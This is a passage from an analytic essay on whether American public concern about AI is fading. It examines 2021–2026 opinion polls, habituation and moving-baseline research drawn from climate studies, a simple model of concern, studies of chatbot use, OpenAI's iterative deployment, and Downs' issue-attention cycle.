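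Suppose a pollster telephones Ruth, a 58-year-old school secretary in Ohio. She says she is more concerned than excited about AI, so the poll counts her among the concerned. But her concern is mild. When the pollster asks her to name the country's biggest problem, she says petrol prices and doesn't think of AI. She expects to retire before a machine could do her job, so she doesn't think AI will harm her personally. She wants the government to regulate AI companies more strictly, but she will vote on the economy. Last spring she went to a public meeting to oppose a data centre, a large building full of the computers that run AI, because a neighbour had told her it would push up electricity bills.

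Two newspapers could quote Ruth's answers, one to report that she is worried about AI and the other to report that AI is not an issue for her. One answer can also change without the other. If petrol became cheap, she might start naming AI as the biggest problem without being any more worried about it.

### Pew's question from 2021 to 2026

Pew Research Center asks people how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel (*American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026). They can answer that they are more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. The latest survey ran from 22 to 28 June 2026, mostly online, with 3,488 adults and a margin of error of plus or minus 1.8 percentage points. The table shows the share who were more concerned than excited.

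| Survey | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Nearly all of the rise happened between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, in the first months after ChatGPT's release. Concern rose 14 points in less than eight months. Meanwhile, the share with equally mixed feelings fell from 46% to 36%, and the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 15% to 10%. So most of the newly concerned seem to have had mixed feelings before, while a smaller number had been more excited than concerned.

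In 2021, Pew asked a slightly different question, which included a short definition of AI and the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs". The 2021 result is therefore a little less comparable with later ones, but the change in wording can't explain the jump, because Pew used its current wording both before and after the jump.

Since 2023 the figure has stayed between 50% and 52%, and chance alone could produce differences that small. The series would meet the ten-point test set out earlier only if Pew recorded 42% or lower in two consecutive surveys, and it has recorded nothing close to that since the jump.

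If AGI arrived with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the June survey was the last one before AGI, and concern was at its joint highest. If AGI has not yet arrived, the series shows only that concern has not faded so far. The series is also a poor basis for forecasting concern in 2030 or 2035. A straight line through the 2021 and 2022 readings would have predicted about 39% for 2023, which was wrong by 13 points.

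Concern among all adults stayed flat, but it moved in opposite directions in two age groups. Among people under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, the first time it had been a majority. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47% over the same three years.

That 12-point fall is the closest match in these data to the prediction that concern will fade. A fall that large, continuing through three surveys in a row, is probably not chance, although the margin of error is wider for one age group than for the whole sample. But the group moved almost entirely towards mixed feelings rather than enthusiasm about AI. Only 8% were more excited than concerned in 2026, compared with 7% in 2023.

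People aged 50 to 64 don't seem to expect less harm, either. In 2026, 72% of them told Pew Research Center that AI will lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 69% in 2024. The prospect of retiring before then doesn't easily explain why they are calmer, because people over 65, who have even less to lose at work, are the most concerned of all. Some of the change may come from people moving between the groups, since anyone who was 62 in 2023 had joined the oldest group by 2026.

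Pew's question doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Someone who is slightly uneasy and someone who is terrified both count as more concerned than excited, so the figure could stay at 52% while those people became much more frightened. And because Pew asks about AI in daily life, a person who enjoys using a chatbot but fears superintelligence might reasonably answer "equally".

### Surveys that show a steeper rise

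Quinnipiac University polled 1,397 American adults by telephone in March 2026. Birnbaum reports in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* that 55% said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025. Seventy percent thought advances in AI were likely to reduce job opportunities, up 14 points from a year earlier. Pew's main figure rose by only two points between June 2025 and June 2026. The two periods mostly overlap, so timing can't explain much of the difference.

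The different answer options can probably explain why Quinnipiac's results moved more than Pew's. Pew offers a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited," which 37% of people chose in 2026. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and nearly nine in ten people chose one or the other. Someone who thought in 2025 that AI would do slightly more good than harm, and now thinks the reverse, would change Quinnipiac's result but could truthfully give Pew the middle answer both times. Opinion may therefore have continued to grow more negative among people with mixed feelings without much effect on Pew's results.

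Pew's question about jobs supports this. The share of adults who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026, and among people under 30 it rose from 61% to 73%. Over the same period, the level of concern moved by one percentage point. Anyone who cites that plateau as evidence that concern will fade is relying on one question, when the same public's responses to other questions were still rising.

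Far fewer people worry about losing their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Gallup published the result on 15 September 2026, so it had probably finished interviewing before the worst of that month's alarm. The question covers technology in general, so some workers may have been thinking of other machines, such as conveyor belts. Still, the gap between 27% and 71% is so wide that many people must expect AI to take other people's jobs rather than their own.

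In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys for Our World in Data, a research site based at Oxford, and found that the wording mattered a good deal. When pollsters offered a middle answer, many people took it and few chose the positive one (9% in both Pew's survey and one by Gallup and Bentley University). But more people were negative than positive in all five surveys. In Pew's survey, the ratio of people who were mainly concerned to those who were mainly excited rose from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one by 2026.

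Roser used only surveys with probability samples, in which the pollster picks people at random from the whole population. Many cheaper polls use opt-in panels, which anyone can join, and their results can be badly wrong. In one such poll, a fifth of Americans under 30 agreed with a statement calling the Holocaust a myth. When Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed. Opt-in polls about AI could be skewed because people who sign up to answer questions online may use the technology more than other people do, or feel more strongly about it.

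Even in a probability sample, many of the people picked never answer, and weighting by age or education corrects for that only if the people who answered think much like similar people who didn't. All of these polls sampled only adults in the United States. People elsewhere may be less concerned, and their concern may have changed at different times, so we can use these polls to test only whether Americans' concern is fading.

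### How AI ranks beside other problems

Every month Gallup asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words, and Gallup sorts the answers into categories. Most mentions of AI presumably go under "Advancement of computers/technology". Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone in July, and fewer than 1% of them gave an answer in that category. The share was also below 1% in every earlier month of 2026 except April, when it was 1%. It was 1% in August and September.

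In a sample the size of July's, 1% is about a dozen people, so the difference between those months isn't meaningful. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% inflation, 11% the economy in general and 10% immigration. People could give more than one answer, and the September answers added up to 133%, so someone who put inflation first could also mention AI. The AI category may miss people who answered "jobs" while thinking of AI, but unemployment also drew only 1% in September, so there can't have been many of them.

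Almost all issues score very low on an open question, so this result doesn't show that hardly anybody cares about AI. Only 3% named healthcare in September, but a month later half of registered voters told Gallup that it was extremely important to their vote. Climate change and the environment drew 1% in September, the same as technology.

Surveys that ask people to rate each issue separately give a fuller picture. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports how registered voters rated 16 issues before the November 2026 congressional elections. Forty-four percent called AI very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy. AI ranked eleventh, between gun policy and the size and scope of the federal government. Environment and climate policy was close behind at 41%.

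Democrats and Republicans differ much more on how important AI is to their vote than on how concerned they are about it. In the June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. When Pew asked about voting, 54% of those backing Democratic candidates called AI very important, compared with 34% of those backing Republicans.

It is less clear whether Gallup had AI on its own list of midterm issues. It telephoned 1,057 registered voters between 1 and 19 October and asked about 11 issues. UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections* mentions six: the economy, healthcare, the war in Iran, immigration, crime and climate change. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, names the first three as the leading priorities. The war ranked third, with 47% of voters calling it extremely important, and climate change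 ranked last at 29%. If AI was among the other five issues, its figure must have been between 29% and 47%.

UA.News' *Emerson ranked war with Iran first among voting factors* reports that in a September poll by Emerson College, AI regulation came immediately after immigration and petrol prices among the issues that mattered to voters. Emerson's pollsters raised the subject themselves, which helps explain why AI did better than Gallup's 1%. People can also want regulation without being especially anxious. Ruth, for example, wants it but would not have brought up AI herself.

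The choice between these measures matters a lot for the claim that concern will fade, because the level of concern is high and could fall a long way, while salience on Gallup's open question is already so low that it can barely fall. A low salience figure when AGI arrives would not by itself show that worry had faded, since the figure was just as low in the summer of 2026, when half the country was more concerned than excited.

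### Jobs, data centres, misuse and loss of control

A single figure for concern combines people who fear losing their jobs with people who fear human extinction. An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults, conducted between 9 and 13 October 2026, asked about several risks separately. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. For people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, the share was 62%, compared with 54% for greater economic inequality and 33% for human extinction.

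That last figure looks low beside one from Quinnipiac, which asked people in September 2026 how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, or 73% in all. He concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk.

He may be right, but we can't tell from the answers how large respondents think the risk is. A family can be very concerned about a house fire, and insure against one, while thinking it very unlikely. The wording "could potentially" also requires people to accept very little. The Ipsos question sets a higher standard by asking whether the risk is high, and a third of the country still said it was. The two questions are too different for the fall from 73% in September to 33% in October to show that people changed their minds.

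CBS News and the polling company YouGov asked more directly about misuse and loss of control. From 16 to 18 September, they surveyed 2,051 adults. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that even more respondents worried about people using the models to harm others. YouGov draws its samples from people who have signed up to take surveys, and Roser left polls of this kind out of his comparison. But the order of the two worries fits the Ipsos results, in which hacking came far above extinction.

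The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed a probability sample of 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. Boston 25 News reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. These are the highest figures in any of the autumn polls, but they measure what people want the government to do rather than how worried they are, since someone who thinks AI is perfectly controllable would also want it to stay under control.

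Data centres are a separate source of concern. In the Ipsos survey, 66% of people opposed building new ones in the United States, and 72% opposed one in their own community. People who objected to a local data centre told Quinnipiac in March that their main reasons were electricity costs, water use and noise, none of which depends on how intelligent the AI is. Pew Research Center found that 61% of registered voters disliked political leaders who supported data centres nearby, and only 8% liked them for it. Opposition to data centres is probably the form of unease about AI that comes closest to changing votes, and it could outlast fear of AI itself as long as electricity bills stay high.

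People also tend to be more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves. In the Ipsos survey, 57% said AI was bad for society, but 49% said it was bad for them personally and 50% said it was good for them. The strongest views were mostly negative, with 17% calling AI extremely bad for society and 2% extremely good, and 15% calling it extremely bad for them personally and 3% extremely good. In the CBS poll, more workers expected AI to make their jobs easier than harder, although workers tended to think it would reduce the number of jobs overall.

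Support for regulation is not limited to people who are mainly concerned about AI. Two thirds of adults in the Ipsos survey thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, as did 54% of Republicans. In the CBS poll, people preferred slowing AI down to stopping it, and most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. It would be hard to do both unless China also slowed down, and a politician could cite the poll to support either a pause or faster development.

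The worries behind these answers could move in different directions on the way to AGI. If employers turned out to need more people, fear for jobs might fade while fear of losing control grew, and Pew's figure could stay the same. Loss of control is the worry most closely tied to AGI and superintelligence, but its figures are the hardest to read as a trend because the 33% and the 73% both date from the autumn of 2026 and have no earlier results on the same question for comparison.

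### Whether the rise of September 2026 has lasted

Many people were still worried weeks after the fever pitch that Shontell described in the second week of September 2026. In the AP-NORC survey at the end of that month, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) reports that half of the 5,062 adults interviewed between 28 September and 4 October were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy. The Ipsos survey took place a week later.

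None of these results shows a rise, because none comes with a reading from before September. Comparing them with older polls by other organisations can misleadingly suggest either a fall or a rise. In March, 55% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in October, 49% told Ipsos that AI was bad for them personally. That could be misread as a six-point fall in concern. Opposition to a local data centre was 65% in Quinnipiac's March survey and 72% in the October one, which could be misread as a seven-point rise in hostility to AI. In both cases, the pollster, the wording and the interview method had changed as well as the date.

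Gallup's open question avoids that problem because Gallup asks it in the same words every month. It shows no rise, with technology at 1% in both August and September. But Gallup usually does its September interviews in the first half of the month, so the September result may reflect only the beginning of the alarm. AI also rarely scores above 1% on this question, so public feeling would have to change a great deal before the result moved.

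Pew has asked another question in the same form before and after September. In July, 44% of adults were very concerned about people who want to work being unable to find jobs, and by early October 48% were. Fear of AI may have contributed to the increase, but so may the state of the economy. The share who were very concerned about petrol and energy prices rose by 14 points over the same period, and people mostly don't blame AI for that rise.

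The Ipsos survey also repeated a question from April about which party people trusted to handle AI. In April, roughly equal shares chose Democrats and Republicans, but by October Democrats led 26% to 19%. In both months, about half trusted neither party. The shift toward Democrats is real, but people can change their minds about a party without becoming more or less afraid of AI.

Repeating AP-NORC's question about the pace of development and comparing the result with the earlier 64% would test whether the worry has lasted since late September. Repeating Quinnipiac's question about harm would show whether opinion has worsened since March. Pew has asked its question in June for the past two years. If it does so again in 2027 and the figure is still close to 52%, the September alarm may have passed, or it may have been strongest among people Pew already counted as concerned, so their greater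 worry would not raise the figure.

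## Getting used to AI through gradual exposure

For public concern about AI to fade before AGI arrives, it has to fall while the technology keeps improving. Altman writes in "The Gentle Singularity" that people soon get used to each advance in AI. If he is right, this might explain how that could happen. There is good evidence that people get used to gradual change, but much of it comes from research on the weather. Applied to AI, that evidence suggests that concern will hold steady or rise unless progress slows.

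### Habituation, familiarity and the moving baseline

People can get used to AI through three separate processes. The first is habituation, in which people react less to something after meeting it repeatedly without harm. For example, someone who moves in beside a railway line might wake at every train for a week and then sleep through them. The second is familiarity, which is knowing from experience what a thing does and where it fails. The third is a moving baseline, in which people's sense of what is normal shifts with recent experience, so gradual change seems small.

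Suppose the school where Ruth works gives her a chatbot to draft letters to parents. At first she feels uneasy whenever she types in a pupil's name. Nothing bad happens, and by Christmas habituation has removed the unease. She has also learned that the chatbot writes good letters but sometimes invents dates, so familiarity has made her more careful about dates and more relaxed about the rest. Two years later, a new version answers the school's telephone. That would have astonished her in 2022, but it seems like a small improvement now because her baseline has moved to last year's version, which could already take messages.

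Different events would undo each process. A leak of pupils' records could bring Ruth's unease back at once, but she would still know about the dates. If the next version could do her whole job, it would surprise her despite her moving baseline, even if no chatbot had ever harmed her.

### Unfamiliar risks and dreaded ones

Many more people die in car crashes than from nuclear power, yet nuclear power often feels more dangerous. In the 1970s, psychologists began using questionnaires to find out why. *How safe is safe enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) applied this "psychometric" method to attitudes towards the risks and benefits of technology. In research that grew out of this work, students, members of the League of Women Voters and experts on risk rated thirty activities and technologies on nine qualities, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether they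 can control it. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end on all nine. People dreaded its risks and thought they were involuntary, unfamiliar, uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic.

The number of deaths was therefore only part of what people were judging. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, listed dread, the potential for catastrophe and the threat to future generations among the other factors that shape how risky a technology seems. Researchers found that most such qualities fall into two groups, one about how new and poorly understood a hazard is and the other about how dreadful and uncontrollable it is. A hazard can score high on one and low on the other.

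Using AI can make it more familiar. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* cites a lack of answers as one reason new technologies are widely feared. People who use a chatbot every day get some answers by learning what it is good at, what it gets wrong and how to correct it.

Using AI seems much less likely to reduce dread. The worst fears about AI concern future systems that nobody has used, and an accident that might happen only once. Ruth can't learn from invented dates whether a far more capable system could escape human control. If the psychometric account is right, everyday use should calm people about everyday AI much more than about superintelligence. It may not calm them even about everyday AI if their employer makes them use it, because people tend to worry more about risks they haven't chosen.

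### How unusual weather becomes normal

The clearest evidence of a moving baseline comes from Americans' Twitter posts about the weather. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) draws on 2.18 billion posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. It uses a list of weather words to identify posts about weather, and compares how much people in different counties remarked on a week's temperature.

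Moore and colleagues found that people remarked less on unusual cold if their county had had similar cold in recent years. For example, if a winter week was 3°C colder than the same week was in the 1980s, people would remark on it at first, but after about five years of such cold they would no longer find it remarkable. The researchers estimated that people based their idea of normal on the weather of two to eight years earlier, not on a fixed idea of the local climate, and that the most recent two or three years of that period counted especially heavily. Hot, humid weather became unremarkable even faster, though that estimate was less precise.

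People might have stopped remarking on the weather because they had adapted, by buying heaters or better coats, and the cold no longer bothered them. Or it might have bothered them as much as ever but no longer surprised them. To find out, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made those posts more negative after five to ten years of exposure, so people had stopped remarking on conditions that continued to make them unhappy.

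If AI follows the same pattern, people may talk about it less without being any happier about it. Posts about the weather are a better measure of salience than of concern, since nobody asked the users whether they were worried. The Twitter results are therefore better evidence that people could stop talking about AI than that fewer would tell a pollster they were concerned.

Moore and colleagues also warned that their results cover only average temperatures, and that people may find storms, floods and wildfires harder to get used to. The break-in at Hugging Face was more like a flood than a change in average temperature. It is also hard to infer people's beliefs from their remarks. In a preliminary analysis, the researchers found that belief in climate change was related to how local temperatures compared with the recent baseline, but they said the connection needed more study.

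The speed of change may matter even more. Moore and colleagues applied their moving baseline to projections of a century of high emissions. The warming was very large compared with a fixed past, but only slightly above zero compared with what people would by then regard as normal, and 26% of years on average would seem cooler than expected. Each year adds only a little warming, which is hard to notice amid the usual variation in the weather. AI has changed a great deal within the same two to eight years, so people could still notice its progress even if their memories are too short for them to notice climate change. Someone who compares the models of late 2026 with those of five years earlier, for example, is comparing them with models from before ChatGPT.

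### Gradual figures and yes-or-no facts

How noticeable a change is also depends on how people learn about it. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 people about an invented town where residents skated on the lake each winter. Some saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, while others saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers made the trend equally strong in both graphs.

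On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the lake graph rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw the temperatures. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, the version published in 2025, gives the difference as 0.40 standard deviations, which is a modest effect. A randomly chosen person who saw the lake graph would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who saw the temperatures about six times in ten.

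A second experiment, with 398 people, suggested a reason. Seventy-three percent of those who saw a lake graph thought there had been a sudden shift, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. Neither graph contained one, because the researchers had generated both sets of data with a constant rate of change. People who thought they saw a shift also rated the impact of climate change higher. Liu and colleagues found that a statistical model designed to detect sudden shifts made the same mistake. A slow drift in temperature can pass for ordinary variation, but a lake that used to freeze most years and now rarely does seems to have changed suddenly.

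Some news about AI resembles the temperature graph, such as a benchmark score that rises by a few points, while other news is yes-or-no, such as whether a machine has passed the Turing test or a company has replaced its translators. When Brockman welcomed everyone to the AGI era, he described years of gradual progress as a line that AI had crossed. If the Townsville result carries over to AI, such announcements make the change seem larger than a graph of the same progress would.

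This finding may not apply very well to public concern about AI. The participants looked at eighty years of data in one sitting, so their sense of what is normal had no time to shift, and they rated the impact of climate change on a town rather than their own worry. The experiments are good evidence that yes-or-no information makes a stronger first impression, but not that the impression lasts.

### A worked example

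A simple model shows what a moving baseline would do to concern about AI. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let x be how capable AI is, on some scale, and let B be the capability people regard as normal. The baseline moves towards the present at a speed that depends on τ, the length of people's memory in years:

dB/dt = (x − B)/τ

Concern is the gap x − B between AI's capability, x, and the baseline people have got used to, B. With a memory of three years, the baseline moves at a rate that would close a third of the gap in a year, but the gap widens again as AI improves.

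Suppose first that capability rises by a steady g points a year. The gap stops changing once the baseline rises just as fast, which happens when (x − B)/τ = g, so the gap is gτ. If AI gains 10 points a year and people's memory is three years, the gap settles at 30 points, and people keep getting used to AI but stay about three years behind.

Now suppose that capability grows exponentially at rate r, so that each year's gain is larger than the last. The baseline settles at a fixed fraction of capability, 1/(1 + rτ), and the gap is the rest:

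x − B = x·rτ/(1 + rτ)

The gap between what AI can do and what people are used to is a constant share of AI's capability, so concern grows as fast as capability does. With capability growing about 15% a year and a three-year memory among the public, the gap is 30% of capability.

The table starts each case with a gap of 30 points. In the exponential case, capability starts at 100.

| What happens from now on | Gap now | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 6 years |
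|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability keeps rising by 10 points a year | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Capability grows by about 15% a year | 30 | 35 | 46 | 71 |
| Growth slows to 5 points a year | 30 | 26 | 21 | 17 |
| Growth stops | 30 | 21 | 11 | 4 |
| Memory shortens from three years to two | 30 | 26 | 22 | 20 |

In this model, concern levels off if AI progresses steadily and rises if progress accelerates. It fades only if progress slows or people's memories get shorter. This is a problem for anyone who expects people to get used to AI during rapid progress towards AGI.

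The result doesn't depend much on the exact form of the equation. Moore and colleagues used a weighted average of temperatures from two to eight years earlier as their baseline. If temperatures rise steadily, that average also trails the present by a fixed number of years, so the gap between the current temperature and the baseline is constant. The gap is small for the climate because temperatures rise only slightly each year.

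Whether public concern grows depends partly on the scale people use to judge AI progress. If the longest job an AI system can finish goes from one hour to two, then four, then eight, its capability is growing exponentially when measured in hours but steadily when measured in doublings. People who notice hours would become more and more concerned, while people who notice doublings would stay equally concerned. Nobody knows which scale is closer to how the public sees AI.

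The model also leaves out dread, news and anything people expect to happen later. Pew's plateau since 2023 looks like the model's steady case, but many other explanations would also fit it. Because the model assumes the same memory for everyone, it can't explain why young adults became more concerned while people in their fifties became less so.

### Do people worry less once they use AI?

*Tailored to you* (2026) cites surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults report using AI daily. In the experiment it describes, people who talked to a chatbot over several sessions came to find it more competent and useful, and felt closer to it.

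In a larger experiment, run in collaboration with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) reports that among those who had personal conversations with it, the preference for discussing personal issues with an AI rose by 11.6% and the preference for a human fell by 10.3%. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) appears to describe the same experiment and explains why it lasted a month. In earlier tests, people had been more willing to confide in an AI immediately after doing so once, but that could have been a passing effect of that conversation.

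These results show people becoming more comfortable with a product, which is very different from becoming less worried about AI. A commuter can depend on her car, enjoy driving it and still fear a crash. People could easily have a month of pleasant conversations with AI and still feel the dread that psychologists measured in the 1970s.

Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, address the question more directly because they tracked people's attitudes to AI for more than a year. They began with a five-week experiment in the summer of 2024. Some participants used an assigned chatbot for at least ten minutes a day to talk about things like stress and personal struggles, while others carried on as normal. In August 2025, 114 of the 149 people who had finished the experiment answered the questions about their attitudes again.

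| Average score | June 2024 | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on AI (5 to 20) | 6.01 | 6.33 | 6.87 |
| Positive attitudes (1 to 5) | 3.84 | 3.90 | 3.65 |
| Negative attitudes (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.17 |

Dependence rose over the whole period but stayed near the bottom of the scale, while both attitude scores fell. Suh and colleagues concluded that people depended more on AI as their feelings about it, good and bad, faded. That would be almost exactly what Altman described, with AI becoming something ordinary that people need and don't think much about.

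The negative score is hard to interpret, however. Suh and colleagues took their questions from an existing questionnaire whose designers score the negative items in reverse, so that a higher number means a more favourable view of AI. Suh and colleagues don't say whether they did the same. If they did, the fall from 3.45 to 3.17 means that people became more negative, and the study is evidence against fading. The two attitude scores rose together during the five weeks and fell together over the following year, which suggests that high scores on both meant approval, but only the researchers can confirm this.

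Even if Suh and colleagues interpret their results correctly, the study provides little evidence about fear of AI's dangers. The questionnaire covers general attitudes, and the participants were a small group from an online panel. AI also changed a lot during the year, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate its changes from changes in the people using it.

Comparing the two halves of the 2024 experiment avoids some of these problems, since the same year had passed for everyone. A year later, people who had used an assigned chatbot every day did not differ detectably from the others in either attitude score. The five weeks of extra use apparently had no lasting effect on how they felt about AI, although a small effect could have gone undetected in a group of this size.

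Few studies seem to follow the same people over several years to track both their use of AI and their worry about its dangers. Without such studies, a poll finding that frequent users are less worried wouldn't establish that using AI reduces worry, because people who were already less worried may be more willing to use it.

### Iterative deployment

OpenAI deliberately exposes people to AI gradually by releasing models step by step, a policy it calls iterative deployment. Altman explained the reasoning in an interview with the journalist Connie Loizos in January 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out. He wanted people, institutions and policymakers to become familiar with AI, learn what it could and couldn't do, and think about the implications early. He thought it better to start while the stakes were still fairly low than to "drop a super powerful AGI in the world all at once".

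Gradual exposure is meant to help institutions adapt as well as keep people calm. Schools need to see a chatbot before they can rewrite their exams for it, and a bank learns more about AI-assisted fraud from a few real attempts than from a forecast. An AI company can also find faults in a weak model before it builds a strong one.

Gradual releases can get the public used to AI only if people notice each step, and they don't always. Altman told Loizos that the model behind ChatGPT had been available to software developers for about ten months before ChatGPT appeared. He had expected the final step to be small and was puzzled by the reaction. Developers had seen a series of improvements, but most other people went from seeing nothing to seeing a machine that could hold a conversation. Concern in Pew's surveys jumped over the following months.

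Critics also worry that adjustment can turn into complacency. If people stop worrying about AI fraud because banks have become better at preventing it, they have adjusted. If they stop because they have heard about so many frauds that another no longer surprises them, they are like the people in the Twitter study who stopped remarking on cold weather that still made them miserable. Moore and colleagues point out that people can come to see a gradual harm as normal in this way, even if they would have chosen to avoid it had they seen it coming.

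Something similar may happen to people who rely on AI at work. Suh and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI immediately improved performance but may have hidden a slow decline in the doctors' own expertise and independent judgement. A hospital that looked only at the results would have no reason for concern. Suh and colleagues think dependence on AI can go unrecognised for the same reason, as more people come to treat heavy use as normal.

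OpenAI's defenders can reply that keeping its models private until it reached AGI would be worse, because people would have had no practice and their first experience of powerful AI might be a disaster. That is a good argument against a sudden release, but it doesn't answer the complaint about complacency, because society could still get used to each step without preparing for the next. Some readers of the Loizos interview also doubted that OpenAI could keep to a pace that suited society once competitors were racing to release models. If each step becomes larger or comes sooner, concern should rise under the moving-baseline model, and schools and banks will have less time to prepare.

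### When exposure makes people more worried

Repeated exposure can also strengthen a response. Psychologists call this sensitization, and it is more likely when the experience is intense or unpleasant. After a burglary, for example, a householder may mistake every creak on the stairs for a footstep. Similarly, each incident like the Hugging Face break-in could make people quicker to become alarmed at the next. That would fit the public mood in September 2026, but showing it would require surveying the same people before and after several incidents.

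The effect of exposure also depends on what people are exposed to. Getting help with a letter from a chatbot gives them a reason to think AI is useful and fairly harmless, but hearing an argument that AI could kill everyone directly affects how much they dread it.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of an audience at Harvard University before and after a discussion of AI risk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that warns about superintelligence, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience took its turn. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 completed matching surveys before and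 after the event.

Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't change their answer, but of the 35 who did, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
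|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The smaller changes among people who already knew the arguments could reflect habituation, but it is equally plausible that these people had heard most of it before and had already made up their minds. The fall among the experts came from only two people. Before the event, Kestin and Soares found no significant relationship between how much people had heard about the danger and how high they thought it was, so long familiarity with the arguments had not made this audience calmer.

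People who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title are probably more worried than most, though, and anyone tired of the subject would have stayed at home. The audience's average estimate before Soares spoke was already 50.5%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. Some attendees may also have felt they ought to give a higher number after the talk, even anonymously. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the paper, and nobody surveyed the audience again to see whether the effect lasted.

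The event is still reasonable evidence that hearing the case for catastrophe can make people who haven't heard much of it more worried, at least for that evening. Most of the public probably hasn't heard much of it. As AI gets closer to AGI, they are likely to use it more, which may lower their concern, and to hear more about its dangers, which may raise it.

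## Competition for public attention, and events that renew it

A war or a recession can push AI's dangers out of the news for months without persuading anyone that AI is safe, and one alarming incident can bring them back. Public attention could therefore easily be low when AGI arrives, but evidence from climate change suggests that attention can fall a long way while concern barely changes.

People can stay concerned about an issue after they stop thinking about it much, as Americans did with the environment. Resources' *Public Opinion on the Environment* describes large majorities in every class and social group as deeply committed to a safe and healthy environment, at a time when most people had turned their attention to other things.

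### The issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs gave the best-known account of how attention fades. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that Americans' perception of most domestic crises reflects a regular cycle of rising interest and growing boredom more than any change in real conditions. He was writing soon after the first Earth Day, when public interest in the environment had grown much faster than the environment had changed. His issue-attention cycle has five stages:

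1. **Pre-problem.** The harm exists and some experts are alarmed, but most people haven't noticed. Conditions are usually worse at this point than they are later, when the public takes an interest.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Dramatic events alarm the public, and people are confident that the country can solve the problem quickly.
3. **Realising the cost.** People learn that a solution would be expensive, and that millions of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
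4. **Gradual decline of interest.** Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and avoid thinking about it, and others are bored. By then a newer issue is usually attracting attention.
5. **Post-problem.** Attention is low, with occasional revivals.

Downs pointed out that the agencies and programmes governments set up while public interest is high usually outlast it. He thought problems that had been through the cycle almost always got more attention and effort than problems the public had yet to discover. Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested part of this by comparing public concern with the US government's organisational activity in different policy areas. Activity peaked at the same time as public concern or just after it.

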